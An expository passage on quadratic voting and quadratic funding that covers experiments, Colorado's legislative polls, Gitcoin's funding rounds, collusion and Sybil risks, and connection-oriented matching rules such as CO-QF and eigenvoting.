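Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, studied people's own preferences rather than ones assigned in a laboratory. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four measures that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote on each measure and divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was. For every measure that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting it.

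About half of the participants then tried QV, and the rest tried storable votes, an older system of Casella's. In this version of storable votes, people cast a regular vote on every measure and add one bonus vote to any one measure. Casella and Sanchez reduced QV to a choice among four colors so that it wouldn't need special software and a training video.

| Color | Votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
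|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each vote had to go to a different measure, so a person could concentrate their influence only by giving up some of the total, as in ordinary QV.

Many people concentrated their votes too much. Given the points they had assigned, 24% should have chosen the single red vote, but 40% did. Casella and Sanchez found that QV worked better in their data if everyone also had to cast a regular vote on each measure. This requirement limits the damage from concentrating too much, but it makes QV more like storable votes.

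In the actual tallies, all four measures had the same result under QV and storable votes as under majority rule, although the immigration measure failed by only 124.6 to 124.4 under QV. Since each sample amounts to a single election, Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections from each by drawing participants at random, with repeats. They measured welfare as the total points that people had given to measures on which their side won. On their scale, 0% is the expected result of tossing a coin for each measure, and 100% means that the side with more points always wins.

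The next table gives their results for the two samples combined, averaged over several models of how people vote, from optimal to partly random.

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | QV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
| Average welfare | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of those minority victories that lowered welfare | – | 14% | 13% |

The differences in average welfare are not statistically significant. In simulations of the QV sample that used people's real choices, QV captured 64% of the welfare that majority rule had missed. But in 36% of the elections that a minority won, welfare was lower than it would have been under majority rule. Both new rules also made people more likely to win on the issues they cared about most, which reduced inequality among voters.

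Casella and Sanchez state openly that the random drawing treats participants' preferences as independent of one another. Real electorates contain organized groups whose members vote alike, and the simulations do not show how QV would perform with them.

### Ranking spending bills in Colorado

After settling the main budget each spring, Colorado's legislators have a small sum left for new bills. In 2019 it was about $40 million, and more than 100 bills costing over $120 million competed for it, according to The Colorado Sun. Chris Hansen, the Democrat who ran the House Appropriations Committee, had tried giving each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 bills the year before, but too many bills ended up with roughly the same total. A friend put him in touch with Weyl. The journalist Rogers reported in WIRED that there were 41 House Democrats and between 60 and 100 bills.

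The members voted anonymously by computer, and a program did most of the arithmetic, though Hansen said some colleagues had to remind themselves what a square was. A bill on the pay gap between men and women came first. Hansen said the poll gave a clearer signal than earlier methods, but that many of the same bills would have received money anyway. The poll was only advisory, and party leaders funded some low-ranked bills they thought too important to leave out. Senate Democrats, worried about computer glitches, ranked their favorites instead. Rachel Zenzinger, the senator in charge, later said ranking was more straightforward and gave a similar result.

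The poll also produced evidence of strategic voting. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had recognized that these would go ahead anyway and had saved their votes for bills in doubt. Theory predicts this behavior when another vote is unlikely to matter. The resulting ranking can help leaders decide which doubtful bills to fund, but it is not a reliable list of what members valued most.

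According to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, both Democratic caucuses used quadratic voting in 2021, when they had $50 million available and over 80 bills to consider, and Senate Republicans joined them in 2022. Groups in the state's executive branch also used it, practicing on their favorite sports teams before voting on policy. A task force of ten public and private agencies considered 19 proposals on behavioral health and found strong support for creating a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt the results of some other polls, which disappointed participants.

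KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reported that by 2023 each Democrat had 99 credits to spend on 140 bills, enough for at most nine votes on any one bill. Legislators disagreed about how much the poll mattered. Hansen said its results closely matched which bills passed. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called it one data point, while a former senator, Kerry Donovan, said it could decide whether a bill survived. Hansen's observation doesn't show how much the poll mattered, since popular bills would tend both to rank high and to pass. Nobody ran the same bills through another method to see whether the legislature would have chosen differently.

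The practice ended because the votes were secret. Hansen had valued the secrecy because it let members express their real preferences without pressure from colleagues. A conservative nonprofit, the Public Trust Institute, sued in 2023, and in January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke the state's open meetings law. The Colorado Sun reported that the Democrats could continue to use QV if they published each member's votes. COLab, a Colorado news organization, noted that the judge called QV "a useful tool".

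Secrecy and accountability are hard to reconcile in a legislature. A secret ballot makes it harder to enforce deals and punish disloyalty, which helps quadratic voting because it depends on voters acting independently. But citizens need to know how their representatives voted to hold them to account. Secrecy would not cause this problem in an election among ordinary citizens.

In April 2024, Colorado's Democratic lawmakers used an optional, signed Google survey to pick their top bills in three categories, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Goodland, in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, reports that this survey replaced the quadratic system. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* dates the whole project from 2019 to 2023. *Plurality* says the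 legislature uses QV "frequently". This is an overstatement, because the polls were advisory, ran for only a few years, and had ended by the time the book came out.

### Taiwan's hackathon and Brisbane's council

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon is an annual government contest in which teams of officials, researchers and activists propose solutions to public problems, such as monitoring air quality. Weyl and Tang say that the public helps choose the winners by quadratic voting. Winners receive a trophy that projects an image of the president presenting the award, which they can use to persuade agencies to cooperate. Weyl and Tang think quadratic voting leaves most people pleased with at least one winner, because voters spread their support over several projects. The contest shows that the public can use quadratic voting, but it doesn't show that the method chooses better projects, since approval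 voting would have the same advantage.

Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested in Brisbane, Australia, whether QV surveys bring officials' decisions closer to what citizens want (*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). They randomly assigned suburbs either a QV survey or a Likert survey on local issues, sent councillors summaries of the answers, and observed how the councillors voted on ten items. When citizens' support was 10 percentage points higher, councillors' support was about 7 points higher, whichever survey the councillors had seen. The pilot included about 25 councillors, too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers also warned beforehand that a more accurate measure of what citizens want would make little difference if councillors distrusted the survey or simply followed their party leaders.

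## Quadratic funding of shared projects

In every vote described so far, the options were set in advance. Colorado's legislators ranked existing bills, and Brisbane's residents answered questions that researchers had written. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) point out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* that quadratic voting assumes a fixed set of decisions and a fixed group of people to make them. They propose quadratic funding (QF) for cases in which neither is fixed. Anyone can propose a project at any time, people who value it form a group by giving it money, and a sponsor adds to their donations according to a formula.

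They think the familiar ways of paying for public goods are inadequate. Donations alone raise too little, as with the park, and a majority may vote down a project that a few streets badly need. Some sponsors already match donations. New York City, for example, matched small campaign donations six to one, up to $175. Buterin and colleagues consider such ratios and limits largely arbitrary and want a formula to set them.

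### The formula

If donors 1 to n give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

When 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. When 10 people give $10 each, it receives $1,000. When one person gives $100, it receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

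The sponsor's share, or match, comes from pairs of donors. Multiplying out the square shows that each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their donations. A hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, each adding $2. The match therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. If the hundred split into two groups of 50 with separate projects, each project receives $2,500, half as much in total as one joint project would. Dividing their money between two projects that they all support doesn't raise the total either.

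### Why the square removes the reason to free-ride

Suppose 100 residents want a playground, and a playground that costs F dollars is worth 2√F dollars to each of them. A $100 playground is worth $20 to each resident, and a $10,000 playground is worth $200. The next dollar spent is worth 1/√F dollars to each resident and 100/√F dollars to all of them together. Spending should continue until the next dollar is worth one dollar to the group, which happens at $10,000.

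Residents giving to a donation box weigh each dollar only against their own benefit. They stop when the box contains $1, because the next dollar is then worth only one dollar to any single resident.

Under QF, a small increase in donor i's gift raises the project's funding at a rate of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ) / √cᵢ

dollars per dollar given. With 100 equal donors the rate is 100, as though everyone else had raised their gift too. Let bᵢ be what the next dollar of funding is worth to donor i. The donor stops when bᵢ times this rate equals one, so

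bᵢ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

Adding this up over all donors gives exactly 1 on the right-hand side, so the next dollar is worth one dollar to the group as a whole. This is the condition for the right amount of spending. Each resident gives $1 and the playground gets its $10,000, although nobody has told the sponsor what the playground is worth.

Buterin and colleagues also considered powers other than 2. A power between 1 and 2 underfunds projects that bring small benefits to many people, and a power above 2 leads to too much spending.

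### Paying for the match

A government could pay for the match out of taxes. In the playground case, each resident would owe $99 in tax on top of the $1 donation and get a benefit worth $200. But residents may notice that a larger donation raises everyone's taxes, including their own, and give less. Buterin and colleagues find that spending may then stop when the next dollar is still worth about $2 to the group. The playground would get about $2,500, a quarter of what it should get.

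Donors have less reason to worry about a philanthropist's money, but that money is limited. Organizers therefore calculate the full match for every project, compare the total with the pool, and scale every match down by the same factor. The table shows three projects that each raised $100, with a matching pool of $1,080. Their full matches add up to $10,800, so each project keeps its donations and gets a tenth of its full match.

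| Project | Donations | Full match | Match paid | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $9,900 | $990 | $1,090 |
| B | 10 of $10 | $900 | $90 | $190 |
| C | 1 of $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

Scaling also weakens the incentive to give. An extra dollar from a resident now brings the playground $10.90 instead of $100. If residents treat the scaling factor as fixed, they donate about 11 cents each and the playground gets about $119. This is much more than the donation box raised but far below $10,000.

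Buterin and colleagues argued that a limited pool would still be divided about correctly, because every widely supported project would fall short by the same factor. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that this is not generally true. By its formula, if the full matches come to 20 times the pool, the next dollar is worth about $1.90 to the backers of a project with two equal donors, but about $16.80 to the backers of one with 100, so moving money from the first project to the second would do more good. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a variant in which projects receive money only from the pool, and the donations can go toward later rounds.

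### Donors who care, and donors who don't know

The proof that quadratic funding is efficient assumes that donors act alone, care only about themselves, and know what a project is worth to them and what others are giving. It also measures benefits in dollars and assumes that wealth is fairly distributed.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, proved that QF overfunds projects when donors also value one another's benefits. Suppose each playground resident cares about the neighbors enough that their combined benefit counts as much as the resident's own. Each then gives $4 and the playground gets $40,000. At that size it is worth $400 to each resident, or $40,000 in all, which just covers its cost. The result depends on how we measure welfare. The paper counts only personal benefits, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the residents' pleasure in one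 another's enjoyment also counted, $40,000 would be the right amount.

When the funding pool is limited, donations made out of sympathy for one group leave less money for others. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one project benefits two people, and another benefits a single person with many friends who donate on that person's behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share approaches the whole pool.

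Donors may also know little about the projects. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who helped run funding rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software and other public goods. Six complained that QF favored the most popular projects. One said that donors choose projects they already know or have a connection to, and another said they have no time to read every description. The second also thought the problem partly corrects itself, since projects that attract attention but don't deliver lose support in later rounds.

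A project such as a bridge is worth little unless it raises enough money to be finished, so people may hesitate to be the first to give. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their money until the project reaches its target.

### Draining the pool

Fraud and collusion do the most damage, because the match grows with the number of donors. Suppose a pool can pay a tenth of every full match, and one person poses as 20 donors who each give $1 to a project they control. Buterin and colleagues calculate that the project receives $40, which doubles the fraudster's money. Their figure leaves out the unmatched part of the donations, and under the rule as they define it, the project receives $58. They also say a fraudster needs more than ten identities to make a profit, but under the full rule two are enough.

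A small group of real people can do the same. Suppose 20 people enter a fourth project in the round shown in the table, give it $100 each, and agree to share whatever it receives. Its full match is $38,000, more than three times the other projects' full matches combined, so it receives $841 of the $1,080 pool, or 78%. Project A's match falls from $990 to $219 and project B's from $90 to $20. The 20 people get back their $2,000 and split the $841.

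Members of such a group have a reason to cheat one another. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 and divide the proceeds, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from contributing. Buterin and colleagues conclude that most such schemes will fail unless members can monitor and punish one another.

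Pasquini is less confident, because the same people often meet again. Suppose two project founders have $100 each to donate. If each supports only their own project, each project receives $100. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives $200. This is the funding version of the trick with two friends and two causes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) finds that colluding this way multiplies each voter's power by √2, which doubles the money when squared. A founder who accepts the other's $50 but puts the full $100 into their own project raises its total to $291. That is tempting in a single round, but when rounds recur every few months, a cheater loses a partner, and Pasquini shows that the arrangement can last. In a group of 25 with unlimited matching funds, colluding pays as long as slightly more than a fifth of the members keep their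 word. When the full matches come to 20 times the pool, about 60% must do so.

Pasquini looked for this pattern in two Gitcoin rounds held in late 2020. When members of a project team gave to other projects, the teams that received those donations reciprocated about 20% of them. He thinks the true share may be higher, because the data may not list every team member. Some of these donors may simply have admired one another's work, and the donation records don't show whether they had agreed to trade donations.

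Buterin and colleagues designed QF to help communities form and direct their own projects, but the proof works only if donors don't already have strong ties outside the system, which they admit is "a bit of a paradox". Weyl and Tang's pluralism starts from the view that people do have such ties. Later formulas therefore give less weight to donors who are connected to one another.

### Sums, donors and changes of rule

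Gitcoin held its first round in 2019. According to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury*, about 200 donors gave $13,000, and the matching pool was $25,000. The Ethereum Foundation and small donors funded the first six pools, and cryptocurrency companies and investors later joined them. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues report that the fifteenth round reached $4.4 million. The twentieth, in spring 2024, distributed $2.2 million among more than 326 projects, according to Gitcoin (2026).

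Other organizations have used the formula too. Giveth, a donation platform, ran the rounds described in *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) and *Stellar Community Launch QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025). It also ran the two main QF rounds of Gitcoin's twenty-fourth funding program, GG24. The table gives approximate dollar values.

| Round | Pool | Projects | Donors | Donations | Pool per dollar donated |
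|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin round 1, 2019 | $25,000 | – | 200 | $13,000 | $1.90 |
| Gitcoin round 7, 2020 | $500,000 | 249 | 1,234 | $210,000 | $2.40 |
| ENS and Octant, spring 2025 | $80,000 | 103 | 744 | $28,890 | $2.80 |
| Stellar, late summer 2025 | $50,000 | 28 | 164 | $2,185 | $23 |
| GG24, October 2025 | $300,000 | 78 | 1,286 | $36,657 | $8 |

In the Stellar round, half of the donations were $2.90 or less. Such small gifts make it easy to take part, but they give little evidence of how much donors care, and they let a group influence how the matching pool is divided with little money.

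The pools have usually been far too small to pay full matches. Pasquini found that in Gitcoin's seventh round, the full matches in two of the main categories came to nearly 20 times the money available. Sponsors increased the main pools by 25% partway through that round, but the shortage barely eased because new donations soon pushed up the full matches. In the eighth round, the full matches in one category came to about 120 times its pool.

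Gitcoin added further rules to deal with popularity and fraud. In its twelfth round, it capped each project's match at 2.5% of a $1 million pool. Ten of 758 projects reached the cap. This freed $414,000 for the others and, by a rough estimate, raised their matches to 1.7 times what they would have been. A cap limits how much a colluding group can steal, but it also reduces the match for honest projects with the widest support.

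By GG24, donors had to pass an identity check and give more than $1 for their donation to qualify, according to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). Giveth also used a formula that discounts connected donors. Staff still found some fake donors who had passed the check, but after the discount these donors had no practical effect on the results. A project called Recon ranked fifth in donations and 28th in matching funds, and its co-founder asked why. Giveth replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified, and that four of those came from people who had supported nothing else. The rules protected the pool but made it hard for honest donors to predict what a donation would achieve, and the efficiency proof assumes they can predict this.

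None of these figures shows whether donors chose better projects than a committee of experts would have. Gitcoin's founder, writing on its forum, credits the organization's work on QF with "$70m in outcomes", but that figure doesn't compare QF with another method.

QF's role at Gitcoin has since shrunk. Gitcoin (2025) reported that it had closed its main business unit and was down to two full-time staff. Its GG24 round offered about $1.8 million through six different methods, including QF. Gitcoin reports that QF donations fell from $95,278 in the previous round to $36,657, partly because the number of QF projects fell from 235 to 78. In mid-2026, Gitcoin announced that it would build an app to help people find local businesses and events. It planned to move its grants program into a new fund, offer QF to groups outside cryptocurrency, and pay for another round in October. The matching pool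 still held $10.2 million in July. Because sponsorship had proved unreliable, Gitcoin also proposed investing part of the pool and spending only the returns.

### Decisions left to donors and decisions made for them

In a QF round, donors decide only where to put their own money, and the formula turns their separate choices into a budget. Nobody votes on a common plan, and no single body ranks all the projects. People who disagree about everything else can support the same project, which doesn't need approval from those who dislike it.

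The resulting budget may not make sense as a whole. Buterin and colleagues assume that the value of each project doesn't depend on which others get money. This assumption fails for a footbridge and the path leading to it, since each is nearly useless without the other, and for two teams writing the same software. Well-informed donors might take this into account, but the formula does not. After GG24, organizers found that money in one round had clustered around analytics and other visible tools. Gitcoin concluded that QF alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure.

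Before donors make any choices, someone has to provide the pool and decide which projects may enter. On Gitcoin, sponsors supply the money and staff or volunteers vet the projects. People who hold Gitcoin's token also vote on the rules. For example, they approved deltajuliet.eth's *GG20 Eligibility Criteria*, which set conditions for organizers who wanted to run their own rounds, and Mathildadv.eth's *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification (Revision)*, which set the subject areas and how much Gitcoin would contribute to each.

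Organizers can also make some of the donors' choices for them. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes a round in which people donated to bundles of 5 to 50 projects and an AI agent divided the money within each bundle.

Power over the rules can be much more concentrated than power over the donations. In *Trust graphs and transitionary stewards*, Gitcoin's founder predicted that the votes other token holders had delegated to him would be influential in an upcoming decision. He added that most of the knowledge needed to judge the proposal was in his own team's heads.

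## Giving more weight to agreement between unlike groups

Caps and identity checks can stop some cheats from draining a matching pool, but they do little about honest donors who already know and help one another. Weyl and his coauthors therefore want to change the matching formula through correlation discounting, which gives less weight to support from people who are closely connected or tend to agree.

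### Why 10,000 votes can weigh no more than 100

The idea goes back to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work. Suppose 10,000 people vote yes or no independently, each with even odds. Most of the votes cancel out, and the typical margin (its standard deviation) is √10,000, or 100 votes. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together therefore has about as much influence as the other 10,000. Plurality compares this to a noisy room, where a listener can follow one nearby voice even though the other voices add up to far more sound, because those voices are unrelated and partly cancel out.

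Penrose applied the result to councils in which each country has one delegate. In a country with n voters, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote at home is about 0.8/√n. A citizen of a country four times as large has half that chance, so that country's delegate needs only twice the power to compensate. Penrose's square-root law therefore makes each delegate's power proportional to √n. As Weyl notes, the European Union's Treaty of Nice roughly followed this law, though the EU has since changed its system. A delegate's power also depends on how many votes a motion needs to pass, so *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* proposes setting that threshold to bring each country's power as close as possible to its voting weight.

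Real voters are neither independent nor a perfect bloc. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, the typical margin among n voters is

√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table applies this to 10,000 voters.

| Correlation | How often any two voters agree | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 3,164 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

A tendency to agree that is too slight to notice in daily life makes the group ten times as influential. The square root is therefore a poor guide to the influence of any large group whose members have something in common.

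### Errors, power, sympathy and capture

Weyl defends the discount with seven simplified models from fields as far apart as statistics and network security. They rest mainly on four ideas.

One is that people who are alike make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a bridge, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2. Their average is only as accurate as the average of

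100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

independent people, and recruiting more people like them would never raise that number above 5. If the 100 came from two groups of 50 whose errors had nothing to do with each other, they would be worth about 9.3 independent people.

This is a good reason to discount similar people's judgments of fact, but not their wishes, since neighbors who want a park aren't estimating anything. Even on questions of fact, the problem is shared error rather than shared opinion. Engineers may agree about a bridge because they learned the same mistake or because they are right, and a rule based only on their agreement can't distinguish the two cases. Weyl admits that the same statistical reasoning would support giving better-informed people more votes, but he thinks a society can agree more easily on who tends to think alike than on who knows best.

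Weyl argues from voting power that a correlated group has more influence than its size alone would give it, so its votes should count for less. But correlation can also justify giving a group more weight. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) study the democracy deficit, their term for how far a council's decisions depart from the popular vote. To keep that gap small, a delegate's weight should match the typical vote margin in the country they represent. Correlation makes the margin larger, so a country whose citizens think alike should get more weight. Weyl's conclusion follows only if the aim is to equalize power between groups, regardless of the popular vote.

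The meaning of equal power is also unclear once votes are correlated. In *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Grimmett distinguishes two definitions of a voter's influence that agree only when votes are independent. Suppose 600 members of a 1,000-member club always vote alike. Each of them has no influence by one definition, because the result would stay the same if that member alone voted differently, but complete influence by the other, because anyone who knows that member's vote knows the result.

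The argument from sympathy starts from the proof that quadratic funding (QF) overfunds projects whose donors care about one another. Friends and families partly solve the free-rider problem themselves, so they need less help from a matching formula. This argument is convincing for a household but much less so for a large group, because citizens of one country may feel solidarity and still not pay for its roads without taxes.

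Weyl's last argument is that a decision is harder to capture when it needs agreement from unlike groups. Suppose three officials must sign before a town can spend its reserves, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, all three are corrupt one time in a thousand. If all three answer to one boss and are corrupt exactly when the boss is, the risk is one in ten. Weyl finds similar reasoning in James Madison's defense of the US Constitution, which chooses officeholders by different methods so that no faction can easily capture them all. The argument suits decisions that could do lasting damage, such as changing a constitution. For everyday spending, requiring broad agreement has a drawback, because it also protects bad arrangements that one group wants to keep.

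Weyl takes it as a good sign that such different models support the same principle, but the models imply different discounts. Two sisters may care deeply about each other and vote for opposite parties, while two strangers who watch the same news channel may share every mistake and feel nothing for each other. The argument from sympathy implies discounting the sisters and the argument from error implies discounting the strangers, so a formula that uses one measure of connection can't match both.

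### From pairs of donors to pairs of groups

Plain QF's match comes from pairs of donors. Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, reduces what a pair adds if the two often support the same things. Donors i and j bring a project

2√(cᵢ × cⱼ) × M / (M + Tᵢⱼ)

where cᵢ and cⱼ are their donations to it and M is a number the organizers choose. Tᵢⱼ measures how much the two donors overlap. To find it, take the square root of the product of their donations to each project, then add up the results for the whole round.

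Suppose M is $10. If two people each give $10 to one project and fund no other project in common, T is also $10, so their match is $10 instead of $20. If they each give $1,000, it is $19.80 instead of $2,000. No pair can bring in more than 2M, so k colluders can take at most k × (k − 1) × M. The 20 people who gave $100 each to their own project in the earlier example would get a full match of about $3,455 instead of $38,000.

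This rule needs no outside information about who knows whom. Gitcoin used it in 2020. But conspirators can avoid the discount by never donating to the same project. As one reader of Buterin's proposal pointed out, they can each promote a different fake project and let strangers donate.

In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin suggest two rules that use known affiliations instead. Cluster Match adds up colleagues' donations before taking the square root. If two colleagues give $8 each and an outsider gives $16, plain QF adds about $61 in matching funds. Cluster Match treats the colleagues as one donor of $16 and adds $32. When colleagues do act as one person, the original proof that QF is efficient holds again.

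Offset Match multiplies each donation by a weight before taking the square root, with lower weights for better-connected people. In the paper's example, Abdu and Belle each count half of the other's benefit as their own, while Abdu and Shou each count a quarter of the other's. The weights must solve three equations:

a + b/2 + s/4 = 1
b + a/2 = 1
s + a/4 = 1

The solution gives Abdu a weight of 4/11, Belle 9/11 and Shou 10/11. The equations make each person's benefit count exactly once in total, including the shares that the others already take into account. If the measurements of sympathy are correct, funding is efficient. But Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that Offset Match can absorb someone's donation without adding anything to the project, which gives that person no reason to take part.

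They wanted a rule that treats groups the way QF treats individuals. If one of two donors raises a gift from $1 to $100 while the other stays at $1, the match rises tenfold, from $2 to $20, but if both raise their gifts to $100, it rises a hundredfold, to $200. Their Connection-Oriented Cluster Match removes this advantage of raising gifts together by taking an extra square root. When it compares two groups, a $100 donation from someone in the first group counts as only $10 if that donor has a tie to anyone in the second.

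In real data from Gitcoin, the groups overlapped so much that the formula reduced practically every donation, and projects ended up with nearly equal amounts. People at Gitcoin worried that the results no longer showed which projects were good, so the designers gave up the guarantee and wrote a milder rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF).

CO-QF compares every group with every other. For two groups g and h, it adds

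2√(G × H)

to the project's match. G is the amount given by donors who belong to g but not h, and H is the amount given by donors who belong to h but not g. Donors who belong to several groups have their donations divided among them. If every person formed a separate group, the rule would be identical to plain QF.

### Two neighborhoods and two projects

Suppose a town has two neighborhoods, North and South. Six people from North each give $4 to a playground. Three other people from North and three from South each give $4 to a footbridge. Each project raises $24 from six donors. The table shows their full matches, with M set at $4 for the pairwise rule.

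| Rule | Playground | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain QF | $120 | $120 |
| Pairwise discount | $60 | $60 |
| CO-QF | $0 | $24 |

The pairwise rule treats the projects alike because the donors have revealed nothing else about themselves. CO-QF takes their neighborhoods into account and gives the playground no match, since nobody from South supports it. If the town has $240 to distribute in proportion to these matches, each project gets $120 under plain QF, but the footbridge gets all $240 under CO-QF.

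The result would change a lot if just one of the playground's six donors came from South. Its CO-QF match would be 2√(20 × 4), or about $17.90, and it would receive about $102 of the pool. Its organizers would therefore have a strong incentive to find one sympathetic southerner, but little to win over the rest of South.

The number of donors within a neighborhood also stops affecting the match. One northerner who gives $12 to the footbridge brings it the same match as three who give $4 each or twelve who give $1. QF was meant to favor many small donors over one large one, but CO-QF does so only across groups. CO-QF also weakens the incentive to give. With unlimited matching money, an extra dollar from a footbridge donor brings the project $2, compared with $6 under plain QF. The $2 return is the right incentive if each neighborhood decides as one person, but donors who decide separately and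 care only about themselves will give too little.

### What happened on Gitcoin

CO-QF needs a list of groups, but Gitcoin knew little about its donors. Gitcoin first looked for public blockchain records of the events donors had attended and the organizations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people who had donated to exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could have defeated this by all supporting one project and each making small donations to a different set of other projects, which would have put them in different groups.

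Gitcoin eventually treated each project as a group and divided each donor's membership among the projects they supported, in proportion to what they gave. Suppose Ana and Ben each give $10 to a wildlife survey. Ana also gives $10 to a library, and Ben gives $10 to a clinic. Half of each survey donation then counts toward the donor's other group, so the survey's match is 2√(5 × 5), or $10, compared with $20 under plain QF. The match would be zero if Ben gave to the library instead of the clinic, or if either of them gave only to the survey.

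Miller and colleagues report in their 2025 study of Gitcoin that the platform hosted 38 rounds after it introduced CO-QF in late 2023. The people running each round could choose plain QF, CO-QF or a weighted average of the two. They used CO-QF or an average in 32 rounds, which distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total.

All eight volunteer round managers interviewed thought CO-QF divided money better than plain QF. Five said it gave a clearer picture of what would benefit the whole community. One complained that people lost influence when they independently reached the same conclusions about which projects were good, as happens to Ana and Ben when they both choose the library.

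Four of the eight managers worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part. One said that under plain QF a donated dollar might bring a project $100, and that this prospect drew in donors and encouraged projects to advertise. Another manager thought CO-QF would increase donations, because people would have to support several projects for their match to count.

The adoption figures show that organizers liked the rule, but not that the money did more good, since nobody compared what the projects achieved. The interview sample is also small, and one of the study's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the rule.

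Miller and colleagues also ran simulations in which 25 people, in five groups of five, donated to a single project with unlimited matching money. They varied how much people cared about others, how much of that concern went to their own group, and how much members of a group differed in how they valued the project. Across all the levels of concern they tested, CO-QF came closer to the best possible welfare than plain QF or unmatched donations. It did well even when people cared as much about members of other groups as about members of their own.

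Some of CO-QF's gain when groups have nothing to do with sympathy may come from spending less. Plain QF overspends in these cases, so almost any rule with a smaller match could improve on it. The simulations didn't compare CO-QF with a version of plain QF that reduces every match by the same proportion. They also included only one project, so they couldn't show whether CO-QF divides a limited pool better.

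### Eigenvoting

The same adjustment works for quadratic voting (QV). Under plain QV, an option's vote total is the square root of what QF would pay if voice credits were donations. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing the QF amount with the CO-QF amount before taking the square root.

Plurality goes further by proposing eigenvoting. Statisticians often summarize many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. Eigenvoting would do the same with voters by finding the patterns that best explain who sides with whom. It would then treat those patterns as the real voters and apply the square root to them.

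Suppose three people always vote together and a fourth votes independently. The table of correlations among the four has two patterns (eigenvectors), one with a strength (eigenvalue) of 3 and the other with a strength of 1. Taking the square roots of these strengths gives the three a combined weight of about 1.7 and the fourth person a weight of 1, instead of 3 and 1.

Weyl and Tang see eigenvoting as a flexible alternative to systems like Lebanon's, which fix the list of recognized groups. If voters stopped dividing by religion and began dividing by age, the patterns would change without a constitutional amendment. The proposal is still a sketch. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen have designed a similar funding rule, called Eigen Match, which they find especially exciting but describe as less developed than their main rule. Real voting data would produce patterns with no obvious name, so a voter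 could know that her ballot counted for 0.6 of a vote without knowing which group she had been placed in.

### Knowing who is who

These rules depend on knowing who is a distinct person. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. Someone with 100 voice credits can cast 10 votes on an issue, but by spreading the credits over four accounts, they can cast 5 votes from each, or 20 in all. If every account comes with its own 100 credits, they can cast 40.

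Lenzi (2024), in *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, tries to avoid the problem without checking anyone's identity. Voters make deposits to show how much they care, and the rule is designed so that nobody gains by voting more than once. But Lenzi assumes that voters don't form coalitions, which excludes the connected groups that correlation discounting is meant to handle.

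The other common approach is proof of personhood, which uses biometrics or social connections to give each person one account. Weyl and colleagues argue in *Decentralized Society* that an attacker can still recruit real people who have no interest in the vote. A list of unique people also doesn't show which of them are connected.

They propose accounts called Souls, which hold "soulbound" tokens. These are digital records of memberships and credentials that holders can't sell or give away, though issuers may be able to revoke them. A university might issue one to each graduate, and a church one to each member. It would be hard to collect a convincing set for a fake person from organizations that know their members personally. The tokens would also show which voters have a lot in common, so they could be used both to detect Sybils and to calculate the discounts.

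To protect accounts, anyone recovering a lost one would need consent from members of most of a randomly chosen set of their communities. This would also discourage people from selling their accounts, because a buyer would know that the seller might persuade those communities to give the account back.

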